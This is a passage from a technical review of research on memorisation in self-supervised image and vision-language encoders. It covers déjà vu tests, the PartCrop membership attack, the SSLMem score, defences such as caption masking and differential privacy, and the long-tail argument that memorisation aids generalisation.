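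The result for λ is surprising because a larger value puts more pressure on the encoder to match the water with the swan, which one might expect to increase memorisation. Meehan and colleagues offer no explanation. They varied λ on only 100,000 images, so the remedy needs testing again before a developer relies on it for a larger dataset.

Larger networks memorised more. The score was lower for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 than for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. It also rose with size among vision transformers, though less steeply. This agrees with the attacks on masked autoencoders, where larger encoders leaked more.

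### What remains without the projector

Most of these results describe the projector's output, but companies and researchers generally release only the backbone. So Meehan and colleagues repeated the test at every layer between the two. In VICReg, nearly all the memorisation was in the last two layers of the projector. In the backbone, the target and reference encoders identified hidden objects about equally well, so the estimate that VICReg memorised at least 10% of its training set does not apply to an encoder released without its projector.

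The loss is applied to the projector's output, so it makes sense that the link between two crops of a photograph would be strongest there. This is another reason a linear probe can miss the problem, since engineers usually attach the probe to the backbone, where this kind of memorisation may be almost absent.

Removing the projector did little to reduce memorisation in SimCLR, whose backbone memorised about as much as its projector and considerably more than VICReg's backbone. Using only the SimCLR backbone, Meehan and colleagues could still find pictures of dams from patches of water in training photographs, but they could not do this with the reference encoder. They suggest that SimCLR's shorter projector leaves the backbone closer to the training loss. Developers would have to test the backbone itself to know whether removing the projector is enough.

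Fine-tuning continues an encoder's training on a labelled task. In one test, a VICReg encoder that had trained for 1,000 epochs was fine-tuned for another 20 to classify images. The déjà vu score dropped sharply in the first few epochs while accuracy on new images improved. After about five epochs the score began to rise again, and by the end it had almost returned to its original level.

The classification task used the same images as pre-training, this time with labels, so fine-tuning could have directly reinforced the link between each background and its object. The experiment suggests that long fine-tuning on the original images offers little protection, but a company that fine-tunes a released encoder on its own photographs might get a different result.

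### Testing a released encoder

The original déjà vu test cannot measure memorisation in an encoder trained on all of ImageNet, because no comparable images remain for training a reference encoder. Training a second encoder also takes a lot of compute. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reference encoder with a simpler model that learns only how backgrounds and objects usually go together.

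One version used a ResNet-50 trained on 300,000 ImageNet images to name the hidden object from the background crop. The memorisation test then used a different 300,000 images. The target encoder could have trained on both sets, but the ResNet-50 had trained only on the first, so it could not have memorised the test images.

The other version uses a naive Bayes classifier, which needs much less computation. An existing image-tagging system first lists what it finds in the background, such as a stove or a kitchen. For a possible hidden object t and tags o₁, o₂ and so on, the classifier calculates

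$$P(t\mid o_1,o_2,\ldots)=P(t)\prod_k\frac{P(o_k\mid t)}{P(o_k)}$$

Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows a microwave. If the tag "stove" is 20 times as common in the backgrounds of microwaves as in backgrounds generally, and "kitchen" is 15 times as common, the estimated probability of a microwave is 0.001 × 20 × 15, or 30%. This is approximate because the formula assumes the tags are independent, which is rarely true of stoves and kitchens.

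For encoders trained on 300,000 images, the ResNet-50 version of the test gave average déjà vu scores close to the original test's. VICReg and Barlow Twins again memorised much more than DINO. With naive Bayes, measured memorisation fell as the classifier used more tags, because the classifier could then account for more of the correlation between backgrounds and objects. A weak reference model therefore makes an encoder appear to memorise more than it does.

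Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared six of the reference models and found that they typically agreed on only about 40% of the correlations. Agreement was just as low among the self-supervised encoders used in the original test. If the target encoder identifies a swan, one reference model may identify it too, so the photograph counts as correlated, while another misses it, so the same photograph counts as memorised. The average score is therefore much more reliable than the label on any one image.

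Kokhlikyan and colleagues then applied the new test to released versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO trained on all of ImageNet. All three memorised less than the versions trained on 300,000 images. The researchers suggest that the larger training set helped the encoders generalise.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the flat scores that Meehan and colleagues found between 100,000 and 500,000 images. Dataset size might matter only above that range, but the released encoders also differed from the smaller-scale ones in other ways. They had trained on the 500,000 public images used to vote on the answer, while the smaller-scale encoders had not. They also came from separate training runs, whose settings may have differed. Training encoders in the same way on 300,000, 600,000 and 1.2 million images would better test the effect of dataset size.

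The released encoders still memorised some images. VICReg's representation of a background crop from one training photograph led to the correct answer, "shopping cart", although the ResNet-50 and naive Bayes models both got it wrong. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ranked images by the confidence of the target encoder's neighbours relative to the ResNet-50's confidence. Images near the top tended to be unusual, while many in the middle came from easily confused categories, such as two kinds of garden spider.

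### Using captions to find objects in CLIP's training images

CLIP's training photographs come with captions and often contain many objects. *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) adapts the test by using the caption in place of the background crop. One caption in the data mentions kitchen workers making dishes, but the photograph also shows a soda can, an apron and a ketchup bottle. If those details can be recovered from the model's representation of the caption more often when the photograph and caption were in its training set, the model has memorised something about the photograph.

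As before, they trained a target model and a reference model on separate data. For each training caption, they used each model to find the public images whose representations were closest to the caption's. An automatic tool then listed the objects in those images and in the original photograph. Precision is the share of objects in the retrieved images that also appear in the original, and recall is the share of objects in the original that also appear in the retrieved images.

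Jayaraman and colleagues summarised the results for a whole training set with the population precision gap, which is the share of photographs for which the target model has higher precision minus the share for which the reference model does. If the target model has higher precision on 40 of 100 photographs, the reference model has higher precision on 31, and they tie on the rest, the gap is 9%. This resembles the subtraction behind the estimate for VICReg, but the gap ignores how much higher the better model's precision was.

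They trained CLIP models on 1 million to 50 million image-caption pairs, usually for 200 epochs. Memorisation fell as the training set grew but remained detectable with 50 million pairs. The models memorised some pairs much more than others. When they ranked the pairs by how close each caption was to its nearest public image, the precision and recall gaps for the top ten could exceed 30 percentage points.

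With 10 million pairs, training for more epochs increased both memorisation and accuracy on ImageNet. Stopping after 20 epochs reduced memorisation but did not eliminate it. Longer training did not always improve accuracy, though. On 10 million pairs from Shutterstock, a stock photography company, ImageNet accuracy fell from 18.2% after 20 epochs to 17.5% after 200.

Other changes reduced memorisation with smaller drawbacks. CLIP training normally varies the images, for example by cropping them, but repeats each caption exactly. Jayaraman and colleagues randomly masked part of the caption text in each epoch and got these results for 10 million image-caption pairs.

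| Share of caption masked | Population precision gap | Population recall gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 30% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 1.9% |

Masking 30% of the text lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 25.2% to 24.1%, and it made the model better at recognising when a caption's words were in the wrong order. Increasing the penalty on large weights from 0.1 to 0.3 raised ImageNet accuracy and also reduced memorisation, though less than masking did. Reducing memorisation therefore need not make a model less useful, even when longer training increases both memorisation and usefulness.

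*Captured by Captions* (2025) points out that counting objects misses some of what a model might retain, such as the arrangement of objects and other visual patterns. It reports no trade-off between reducing memorisation and preserving performance when memorisation is measured directly from the model's representations.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also adapted their less compute-intensive test to CLIP. They replaced the reference model with an existing text model, which finds public captions similar to the training caption and predicts the objects in their images. For a CLIP model trained on 40 million Shutterstock pairs, the precision gap was 7%, compared with 6% in the original test. The gap was also 7% for a released CLIP model trained on 15 million pairs from YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs.

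This result does not support Kokhlikyan and colleagues' broader conclusion that released models memorise less than versions trained on smaller subsets, because the two CLIP models had different architectures and unrelated training sets. The comparison also changed with the search method. When they matched the training captions with public images instead of public captions, the precision gap was 14% for the released model and 8% for their own.

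## MAE, DINO and MoCo when training is halved or doubled

EncoderMI detects little in masked autoencoders, and the reconstruction attack needs an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, so neither can show whether longer training affects masked autoencoders and other encoders in the same way. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues introduced PartCrop, a membership attack that works on both. When they halved the training of an MAE and a MoCo encoder, the attack became slightly less accurate, but so did a classifier that used the encoder. Training DINO for 800 epochs instead of 400 improved the classifier a lot and the attack a little. Extending training to 1,600 epochs improved only the attack.

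### Comparing small crops with the whole image

The PartCrop attack relies on how an encoder responds to part of an object. Zhu and colleagues cut a dog's muzzle and the seat of a chair out of photographs by hand, then compared the encoder's output for each part with its output for every position in the full photograph. In training photographs, the part usually matched a few positions strongly and the rest weakly, while in unseen photographs the similarities were more even. MAE, DINO and MoCo all showed this difference. These were only a few hand-picked examples, but the attack applies the same idea to thousands of images.

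The attacker first passes the whole image through the encoder and keeps the feature map, which has one representation for each position. A CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide, so dividing it into 8-pixel patches gives 16 positions. She then takes 128 random crops, each covering 8% to 20% of the image, and obtains a single representation p for each crop. If χ_j is the representation at position j, the share of the crop's response that goes to that position is

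$$v_j=\frac{\exp(\chi_j\cdot p)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\chi_k\cdot p)}$$

where N is the number of positions. To measure how uneven the response is, she compares it with a flat one:

$$e=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{1/N}{v_j}$$

The score is zero if every position gets the same share, and it grows as the response becomes more concentrated. Suppose an image has four positions. A crop from a member might give shares of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, for a score of 0.43. A crop from a non-member might give 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, for a score of 0.05.

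The attacker also calculates a second score for each crop, using random numbers from a bell curve in place of the flat response. She sorts the scores of each type and feeds all 256 numbers to a small neural network trained on images whose membership she knows. Against MoCo on CIFAR-100, the two scores together were 77% accurate, compared with about 70% for either alone, though it is not obvious why a random comparison should help.

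PartCrop can work for both contrastive learning and masked image modelling because both train the encoder on parts of objects. *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* (2023) describes contrastive learning as a part-to-whole task, because a random crop often shows only part of an object and the projector has to infer the whole from it. It describes masked image modelling as a part-to-part task, in which the network infers the hidden parts from the visible ones. If repeated training sharpens the response to parts of the training images, PartCrop can detect this without using the augmentations or masks from training.

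The effect of crop size supports this explanation. With crops covering 1% to 3% of the image, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to about 50% for MAE and DINO and 55% for MoCo. It was about as low with crops covering at least half the image, which usually show most of the object.

PartCrop needs the feature map, though. A company that returned only one averaged representation per image would block this form of the attack, even if its encoder had memorised just as much.

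### How well PartCrop works

Zhu and colleagues trained all three encoders for 1,600 epochs on the full training sets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. MAE and DINO used a ViT-Small, and MoCo used a ResNet-18. The attacker knew half of the members and half of the non-members and had to classify the rest. The table compares PartCrop's accuracy with that of EncoderMI, which measures the similarity between views of an image.

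| Encoder | Dataset | EncoderMI | PartCrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | CIFAR-10 | 53.2% | 57.7% |
| MAE | CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 58.4% |
| MAE | Tiny-ImageNet | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| DINO | CIFAR-10 | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| DINO | CIFAR-100 | 55.5% | 60.6% |
| DINO | Tiny-ImageNet | 63.9% | 56.1% |
| MoCo | CIFAR-10 | 60.8% | 78.8% |
| MoCo | CIFAR-100 | 57.3% | 77.2% |
| MoCo | Tiny-ImageNet | 62.3% | 73.8% |

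PartCrop did better in seven of the nine comparisons, but EncoderMI was clearly better against DINO on two datasets. The two attacks also seem to use partly different evidence. When Zhu and colleagues gave one network the features from both, its accuracy against DINO on CIFAR-100 rose from 60.6% to 62.0%.

PartCrop also had some success against five other training methods on CIFAR-100, with accuracy from 55% for VICReg to 69% for SwAV. EncoderMI never got above 54% on those encoders.

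Zhu and colleagues made the generous assumption that the attacker knows half of the training images, in order to estimate the most an attacker could achieve. An attacker who knew only 10% of them still reached 56.7% accuracy against DINO on CIFAR-100. An attacker who knew none could train the attack on their own encoder. Accuracy in that case ranged from 79%, for an attack trained on CIFAR-100 and applied to CIFAR-10 with MoCo, to 52%, for one trained on CIFAR-10 and applied to Tiny-ImageNet with MAE.

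A low PartCrop score does not show that an encoder has memorised little. The reconstruction attack by Li and colleagues classified 73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after 500 epochs of MAE training, whereas PartCrop reached 58% after 1,600. The two MAE encoders differed in size, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in memorisation. But Li and colleagues also had a copy of the encoder and used its training task, which probably gave them a stronger signal.

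### The cost of stopping early

Zhu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with half as many epochs to test whether shorter training would protect the training images. They measured each encoder's usefulness by training a linear classifier on its representations, and the classifier's accuracy is listed below as task accuracy. DINO has three entries because they used 800 epochs as its normal length in this experiment and 400 as half, while the earlier comparison used 1,600. The 1,600-epoch entry combines the attack accuracy from that comparison with a task accuracy from a footnote.

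| Encoder | Epochs | Attack accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 800 | 56.9% | 45.1% |
| MAE | 1,600 | 58.4% | 48.3% |
| MoCo | 800 | 74.6% | 41.4% |
| MoCo | 1,600 | 77.2% | 44.0% |
| DINO | 400 | 57.0% | 49.8% |
| DINO | 800 | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| DINO | 1,600 | 60.6% | 47.0% |

Stopping MAE at 800 epochs lowered attack accuracy by 1.5 points and task accuracy by 3.2 points. For MoCo, both fell by 2.6 points. Most of the leakage remained, since the attack on MoCo was still almost 25 points better than guessing. A developer who stopped training early would lose a noticeable amount of task accuracy for a small gain in privacy.

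Between 400 and 800 epochs, DINO's leakage and usefulness both rose, as they did for the other two encoders. Between 800 and 1,600, attack accuracy rose another 2.5 points while task accuracy fell 10.1. Stopping at 800 epochs instead of 1,600 would therefore have improved both privacy and usefulness. Stopping at 400 instead of 800 would have reduced attack accuracy by 1.1 points but task accuracy by 7.3.

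The three DINO results come from different parts of the paper, but the settings appear to match. Zhu and colleagues describe the same ViT-Small, dataset, batch size and attacker throughout. MAE and MoCo each have the same attack accuracy at 1,600 epochs in both experiments, so the attack evidently did not change. The commands on the *PartCrop* code page agree with the paper's description of the 1,600-epoch DINO run. The page has no separate commands for the shorter runs, so their settings could differ slightly.

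A bigger concern is that some of these changes could be due to chance. Every recall figure in the comparison of attacks on MAE, DINO and MoCo is a multiple of 0.02%, which suggests that each test used 5,000 members. The precision figures suggest about as many non-members. If so, the random error in each accuracy is about half a percentage point, not counting variation between training runs. DINO's rise of 1.1 points between 400 and 800 epochs could easily be chance. The later rise of 2.5 points and the drop in task accuracy are harder to dismiss, but Zhu and colleagues do not report repeated runs for this experiment.

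The attack on DINO also made different kinds of mistakes after longer training.

| DINO epochs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 58.5% | 51.1% | 54.5% |
| 800 | 59.4% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| 1,600 | 66.9% | 41.1% | 50.9% |

After 1,600 epochs the attack found fewer of the members, but it was right more often when it called an image a member. Calculated from these figures, the share of non-members wrongly labelled as members fell from about 36% at 400 epochs to 20% at 1,600. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell throughout, but this does not necessarily mean that leakage decreased, because F1 depends on the cut-off. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall. The AUC would show more clearly whether members had become easier to separate, but Zhu and colleagues do not report it.

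They attribute DINO's lower task accuracy at 1,600 epochs to overfitting. The sharper response to training images fits that explanation, but a small rise in attack accuracy cannot by itself account for a ten-point drop. DINO may also have lost useful structure in its representations of all images, as Dai and colleagues found in their segmentation experiments.

The choice of images for the classifier could also have contributed to the drop. The code appears to train the classifier on CIFAR-100's training images, which are members, and to test it on non-members. If the encoder represents the two groups differently, a classifier fitted to members will do less well on non-members, even if the representations of new images are no worse than before. Liu, Qu and colleagues avoided this by training their classifier on images the encoder had not trained on. Doing the same with DINO at 800 and 1,600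 epochs would show how much of the drop remains.

The amount of training alone is unlikely to explain DINO's decline on CIFAR-100. Training for 1,600 epochs on the dataset's 50,000 images means processing 80 million images, while a normal 400-epoch DINO run on ImageNet processes about 500 million. The decline came after much less training but four times as many passes over each image, which suggests that repetition contributed, although the two datasets also differ in image size and variety.

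### Differential privacy and narrower crops

Zhu and colleagues tested two other defences in the same experiment. Differentially private training adds noise to each update to limit how much any one image can affect the encoder. The other defence, which they devised against PartCrop, raises the minimum size of a training crop from the usual 20% of the image to 50%. The first figure in each cell is the attack's accuracy and the second is the classifier's.

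| Encoder | No defence | Half the epochs | Differential privacy | Larger crops only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 58.4% / 48.3% | 56.9% / 45.1% | 54.5% / 13.2% | 54.3% / 46.8% |
| DINO | 58.1% / 57.1% | 57.0% / 49.8% | 54.4% / 11.7% | 55.1% / 50.9% |
| MoCo | 77.2% / 44.0% | 74.6% / 41.4% | 50.0% / 23.1% | 71.3% / 35.4% |

Differential privacy made the encoders nearly useless for this task. MAE and DINO picked the right category out of 100 only 12% to 13% of the time. The attack still did slightly better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues took their settings from a tutorial on training a private image classifier, so settings chosen for self-supervised training might have preserved more accuracy.

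For MAE and DINO, using only larger crops gave lower attack accuracy and higher task accuracy than stopping early. For MoCo, it reduced the attack's accuracy by 5.9 points but the classifier's by 8.6, a greater loss of classifier accuracy per point of protection than with early stopping. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is limited, especially for MoCo.

It is also unclear whether this defence reduces memorisation or only makes it harder for PartCrop to detect. The attack relies on small crops, and an encoder trained only on larger ones may respond differently to small crops regardless of what it has memorised. Larger crops also make the views of each image more alike. Because varied views slow the fitting of individual images, this could help the encoder fit them sooner. Zhu and colleagues do not report EncoderMI's accuracy on the defended encoders, which would have been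 a useful check.

More varied training images may protect better against PartCrop. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, training MoCo with random rotations reduced PartCrop's accuracy from 77.2% to 73.9%. Training on images altered to mislead the encoder reduced it to 68.9%, and mix-up, which blends pairs of images, reduced it to 56.9%. Zhu and colleagues do not give task accuracy for these encoders, so it is unclear whether the protection made them less accurate.

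### Training on 1%, 10% and 100% of ImageNet

In the 2025 extension of their paper, Zhu and colleagues moved from small photographs to ImageNet. They used a ResNet-50 for MoCo and a ViT-Base for DINO and MAE, and trained each on all of the images or on subsets of 1% or 10% that kept all 1,000 categories. For the full dataset, they used released encoders where they could. They trained each method for the same number of epochs at every dataset size. They repeated the experiment three times and averaged the results, which they show mainly in graphs.

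The researchers expected an encoder trained on more images to leak less about each one. MAE did leak less as the dataset grew. DINO leaked more with 10% of the images than with 1%, then less with all of them. With MoCo, PartCrop's accuracy rose with each increase in data and reached 66.0% on the full dataset.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that MoCo responds more sharply to parts when the dataset is larger, because it has to distinguish each image from more alternatives. They expected leakage to fall eventually as the dataset grew, because the network's size stayed the same. To test this, they used PartCrop to attack a MoCo encoder trained on ImageNet-22K, which has about 13 million images. The attack's accuracy was only 51.4%. They conclude that larger training sets reduce the risk for all three methods, though more gradually for contrastive ones.

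For MoCo, that conclusion depends heavily on the single result from ImageNet-22K. Leakage may rise with dataset size before that point simply because MoCo trains for longer, since more images mean more training steps at a fixed number of epochs. With batches of 256 images, 100 epochs would take about 5,000 steps on 1% of ImageNet and 500,000 on all of it. The encoder trained on 1% may therefore have learned too little for members and non-members to differ much.

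Earlier experiments with MoCo make this plausible. Liu, Qu and colleagues reached about 91% accuracy with EncoderMI on a MoCo model trained for 1,600 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, fewer than the roughly 13,000 in 1% of ImageNet. MoCo can therefore memorise even a small training set if it trains for long enough.

MoCo's queue could also have affected the smallest run. The default queue stores 65,536 outputs, or about five for each image in the 1% subset. The loss treats every stored output as coming from a different image, so the encoder would sometimes have to push apart two views of the same image. Sun and colleagues kept their queue smaller than the training set because they expected this to improve training. If Zhu and colleagues kept the default, the queue would have interfered with training more with 1% of the images than with 10% or 100%.

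Fixing the number of steps instead would make the number of passes differ, as it did in the experiments by Xie, Zhang and colleagues. A better experiment would combine the two designs by training on all of ImageNet for 100 epochs, on a tenth of it for 100 epochs and on the same tenth for 1,000 epochs. The first two runs would have the same number of passes, and the first and third would have the same number of steps. If leakage on the smaller dataset rose sharply between 100 and 1,000 epochs, the 100-epoch run would have been too short for a fair comparison.

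The images used to test the attack also changed with the training set. At each size, Zhu and colleagues drew 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members to train the attack, and as many again to test it. They argue that the results are comparable because all the images come from ImageNet. Random sampling should keep the average difficulty similar, so changing the test images probably added random error without favouring one size. Still, putting the same 10,000 photographs into all three training sets, and using only those as members, would have shown directly how the other training images affected the attack's ability to detect them.

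The ImageNet-22K result is harder to compare because that dataset adds thousands of new categories as well as more photographs. Zhu and colleagues give few details of how they ran this test.

The attack itself may be part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues found that their small attack network could fail completely on ImageNet. Two altered versions were exactly 50% accurate against MoCo, but both reached 66.2% after changes to their activation function and normalisation. A result near 50% may therefore mean only that the attack network failed to train. This could apply to the original design's 51.4% on ImageNet-22K, and to the 50.0% against MoCo with differential privacy on CIFAR-100, where the attack labelled every image a member.

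### Larger encoders

The ImageNet experiment on encoder size is easier to interpret because the training and test images stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues compared three encoder sizes for each method, trained for the same number of epochs, and again averaged three repeats. PartCrop was generally more accurate on larger encoders.

This agrees with the results of Li and colleagues for masked autoencoders and of Sun and colleagues for MoCo, who used different attacks. PartCrop gives its attack network 256 numbers per image whatever the size of the encoder, so the improvement did not come simply from the attacker having longer representations to work with. However, the encoders used the standard training settings for their size, and any differences between those settings could account for part of the improvement.

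## Memorisation scored image by image, and the case that it helps

The attacks on MAE, DINO and MoCo predict whether an image was in the training set, but they do not measure how strongly the encoder memorised it. In *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024) introduced SSLMem, a score that estimates this for each image. Removing the highest-scoring images from the training set reduced encoders' downstream accuracy more than removing random images did. They conclude that encoders need memorisation to generalise well, but accuracy may have fallen further only because the highest-scoring images are unusually informative.

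### The SSLMem score

The score starts from the alignment loss, which is the average distance between an encoder's representations of two augmented views of an image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(f,x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\left[d\big(f(x'),f(x'')\big)\right]$$

Here f is the encoder, x′ and x″ are random views of image x, and d is ordinary distance. EncoderMI uses much the same signal. SSLMem adds a reference, as the leave-one-out definition of memorisation requires:

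$$m(x)=\mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(g,x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(f,x)\right]$$

The encoders f were trained on the whole dataset, and the encoders g on the same dataset without x. The table covers three invented images.

| Image | Loss when trained without it | Loss when trained with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car from the side | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
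| Car lying on its roof | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Crowded market | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

The ordinary car has the best alignment, but the encoder would have aligned it almost as well without training on it, because its wheels and windows look like those of many other cars. An attack with a loss cut-off of 0.3 would classify it as a training image whether or not the encoder had trained on it. The upturned car ends with a loss two and a half times as high, yet the encoder has memorised it far more. In a real MAE trained on CIFAR-10, the images with the lowest losses also did not have the highest memorisation scores.

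Wang, Kaleem and colleagues approximated the score by training two encoders on 40,000 shared images plus 5,000 unique to each. They scored the 5,000 images that only the first encoder had seen. They divided the score differences by their range, largest minus smallest, so one extreme image can shift the average. Small differences between encoders' averages are therefore weak evidence that one memorises more than another.

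For the MAE, the average score was 0.307 on the first encoder's own images, −0.312 on the second's, and almost exactly zero on the shared ones. On 5,000 test images that neither encoder had trained on, it was 0.10, which is odd because the design treats the two encoders alike and should give an average near zero. The first two scores are nearly symmetric, which is evidence against a general advantage for the first encoder, but the paper does not fully explain the test-image score.

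### Which images score highest

The highest-scoring images tended to be atypical, such as strangely drawn digits or vehicles photographed from unusual angles. Random crops of a typical image resemble crops of other training images, so an encoder learns to align them even without training on that image, but few other training images resemble an atypical one.

Wang, Kaleem and colleagues also ranked the 5,000 images by score for each encoder and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.21 to 0.26 between self-supervised encoders, so two encoders agreed on about 60% to 63% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Between self-supervised and supervised models, tau was only 0.07 to 0.11.

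They conclude that the two kinds of training memorise different images. But supervised models trained for 10 and 100 epochs also agreed poorly with each other, with a tau of 0.13. Some of the disagreement may therefore be noise, and comparing repeated runs of one method would show how much.

Methods with higher average scores also tended to be more accurate. On CIFAR-10, MAE scored 0.307 with a linear-probe accuracy of 67.4%, and SimCLR scored 0.339 with 77.1%. SimCLR trains directly for alignment while MAE does so only indirectly, which could explain MAE's lower score regardless of how much it has memorised. On the déjà vu test, MAE scored higher than DINO and VICReg.

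The effect of the MAE mask ratio also depends on how memorisation is measured. The average SSLMem score peaked when training hid 75% of each image and fell to 0.249 at 90%, whereas the attack by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10 was still getting stronger at 90%.

Wang, Kaleem and colleagues found that with longer MAE training, SSLMem kept rising after the training loss and downstream accuracy had levelled off, especially for the most memorised tenth of the images. They show this only in a graph. For a DINO encoder, they report that the average score rose from 0.314 after 100 epochs to 0.327 after 300, while accuracy rose from 69.1% to 75.4%. This change in score is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so the MAE graph is better evidence that memorisation can continue after accuracy stops improving.

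### Removing the most memorised images

For the removal test, Wang, Kaleem and colleagues trained MAE encoders on separate sets of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They removed between 500 and 16,000 of the highest-scoring images from one set and trained again, then did the same with randomly chosen images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10 fell more when they removed the highest-scoring images.

The results below are for a ViT-Base MAE trained on ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet experiments normally used 100,000 images, so 20,000 would be a fifth of the training set.

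| Task | None removed | 10,000 most memorised | 10,000 random | 20,000 most memorised | 20,000 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 68.2% | 64.3% | 66.8% | 58.9% | 62.9% |
| Food-101 accuracy | 59.0% | 55.2% | 56.8% | 50.1% | 53.1% |
| Flower102 accuracy | 60.1% | 56.3% | 58.1% | 51.5% | 55.3% |
| Segmentation overlap | 45.4 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| Depth error | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.292 | 0.311 | 0.302 |

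Removing 20,000 random images lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the 20,000 most memorised images lowered it by 9.3, a difference of 4.0 points. The difference was smaller for segmentation, perhaps because the researchers retrained the whole encoder for that task.

There are two reasons for caution about the exact size of the effect. Elsewhere, the paper reports 60.4% accuracy for a ViT-Base MAE on ImageNet, well below the starting figure here, without explaining the difference. The CIFAR-10 test used encoders trained on entirely separate sets of images, a design the researchers reject for their main score because it makes the effect of any one image harder to isolate.

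### The long-tail argument

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why classifiers trained with labels might need to memorise individual examples. Feldman applies the leave-one-out score to labels. If training on an example raises the probability that the classifier labels it correctly from 30% to 95%, the score is 0.65.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. "Bird", for example, includes many species, photographed close up, among leaves or against the sky. In a long-tailed distribution, a few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, so a training set will contain some of them exactly once. If the other images give no clue to the label of such an image, the classifier has to memorise the label or guess it.

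Memorising the example is useful if the same subpopulation turns up again. A subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n should appear about once in the next n images, while a much rarer one will hardly ever reappear. The learner cannot distinguish the two from a single example, so it has to memorise examples of both kinds to benefit from the more frequent kind.

For a simplified model in which each subpopulation is a single point, Feldman proves that

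$$\text{error}\;\geq\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\times\text{number of single examples misclassified}$$

where both the error and the number are averages. The cost of each misclassified example is

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. In words, τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation from which the training set contains exactly one example.

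Feldman works through a case with n = 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that a learner misclassifies adds about 0.47/n to its error. A learner that does not fit them would have an error about 7 percentage points above the minimum. With ten equally common classes, that minimum is about 15%.

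The argument extends to some wrong labels. If the only example of a subpopulation has the wrong label, the learner may have no better guess. But if many examples of the same kind are correctly labelled, memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm. Usynin and colleagues add that some memorised rare examples don't affect the prediction for any test image.

Real photographs never repeat exactly, so Feldman also has to assume what he calls coupling, which means that getting one example of a subpopulation right makes the model more likely to get others right. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument and suggests that memorising rare features may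 also help a model handle new combinations of them.

### Does the argument work without labels?

A label can contain information that a classifier could not work out from the image and the other training examples. Self-supervised training instead takes its target from the image itself, so an encoder with good general features might align the views of a rare bird without having trained on that species. It is therefore less obvious that the encoder needs to memorise single examples.

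Wang, Kaleem and colleagues offer a partial link between the two settings. Suppose an encoder keeps all views of a rare image x within a distance c of each other, and its output changes at most L times as fast as its input. If a new image z is at distance β from some view of x, then

$$d\big(f(x),f(z)\big)\leq L\beta+c$$

With L = 2, β = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the two representations are at most 0.25 apart. A later classifier that has a label for x is then likely to give z the same label, provided other classes are further away. This is a form of Feldman's coupling, but it does not prove that an encoder trained without x would do worse. The researchers call the result a potential correlation and leave a fuller analysis for later.

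The removal test also leaves open whether memorisation helps. An image gets a high SSLMem score when the encoder can learn little about it from other training images, and such an image is also hard to replace. Removing it could therefore reduce accuracy even if the encoder had used it only to learn general features. For example, an encoder might learn something about artificial light from the only photograph of a bridge at night, and this could help with many other scenes.

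A second experiment fits this explanation. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues used SimCLR to score 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for memorisation, then trained again on only the most memorised ones. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 63.3% with the full set, 63.2% with the top 20,000 images and 59.7% with the top 12,000. The 5,000 lowest-scoring images evidently added little, as one would expect if they resembled the rest. The researchers do not report accuracy for random subsets of the same sizes.

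If the long-tail argument explains the removal result, most of the lost accuracy should be on test images that resemble the removed ones. If the removed images mainly taught general features, the loss should be spread more widely. The paper gives only the average accuracy for each dataset, so the losses on food and flower datasets fit either explanation.

Wang, Kaleem and colleagues also reduced memorisation without removing images. Training with differential privacy lowered the average memorisation score from 0.307 to 0.182 at a weak setting and 0.107 at a stronger one, while accuracy fell from 69.4% to 54.2% and 33.7%. In another test, they penalised the encoder for aligning views too closely, and both memorisation and accuracy fell. Neither experiment isolates the effect of memorisation, because the noise in private training makes everything harder to learn and the representations owe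 much of their usefulness to alignment.

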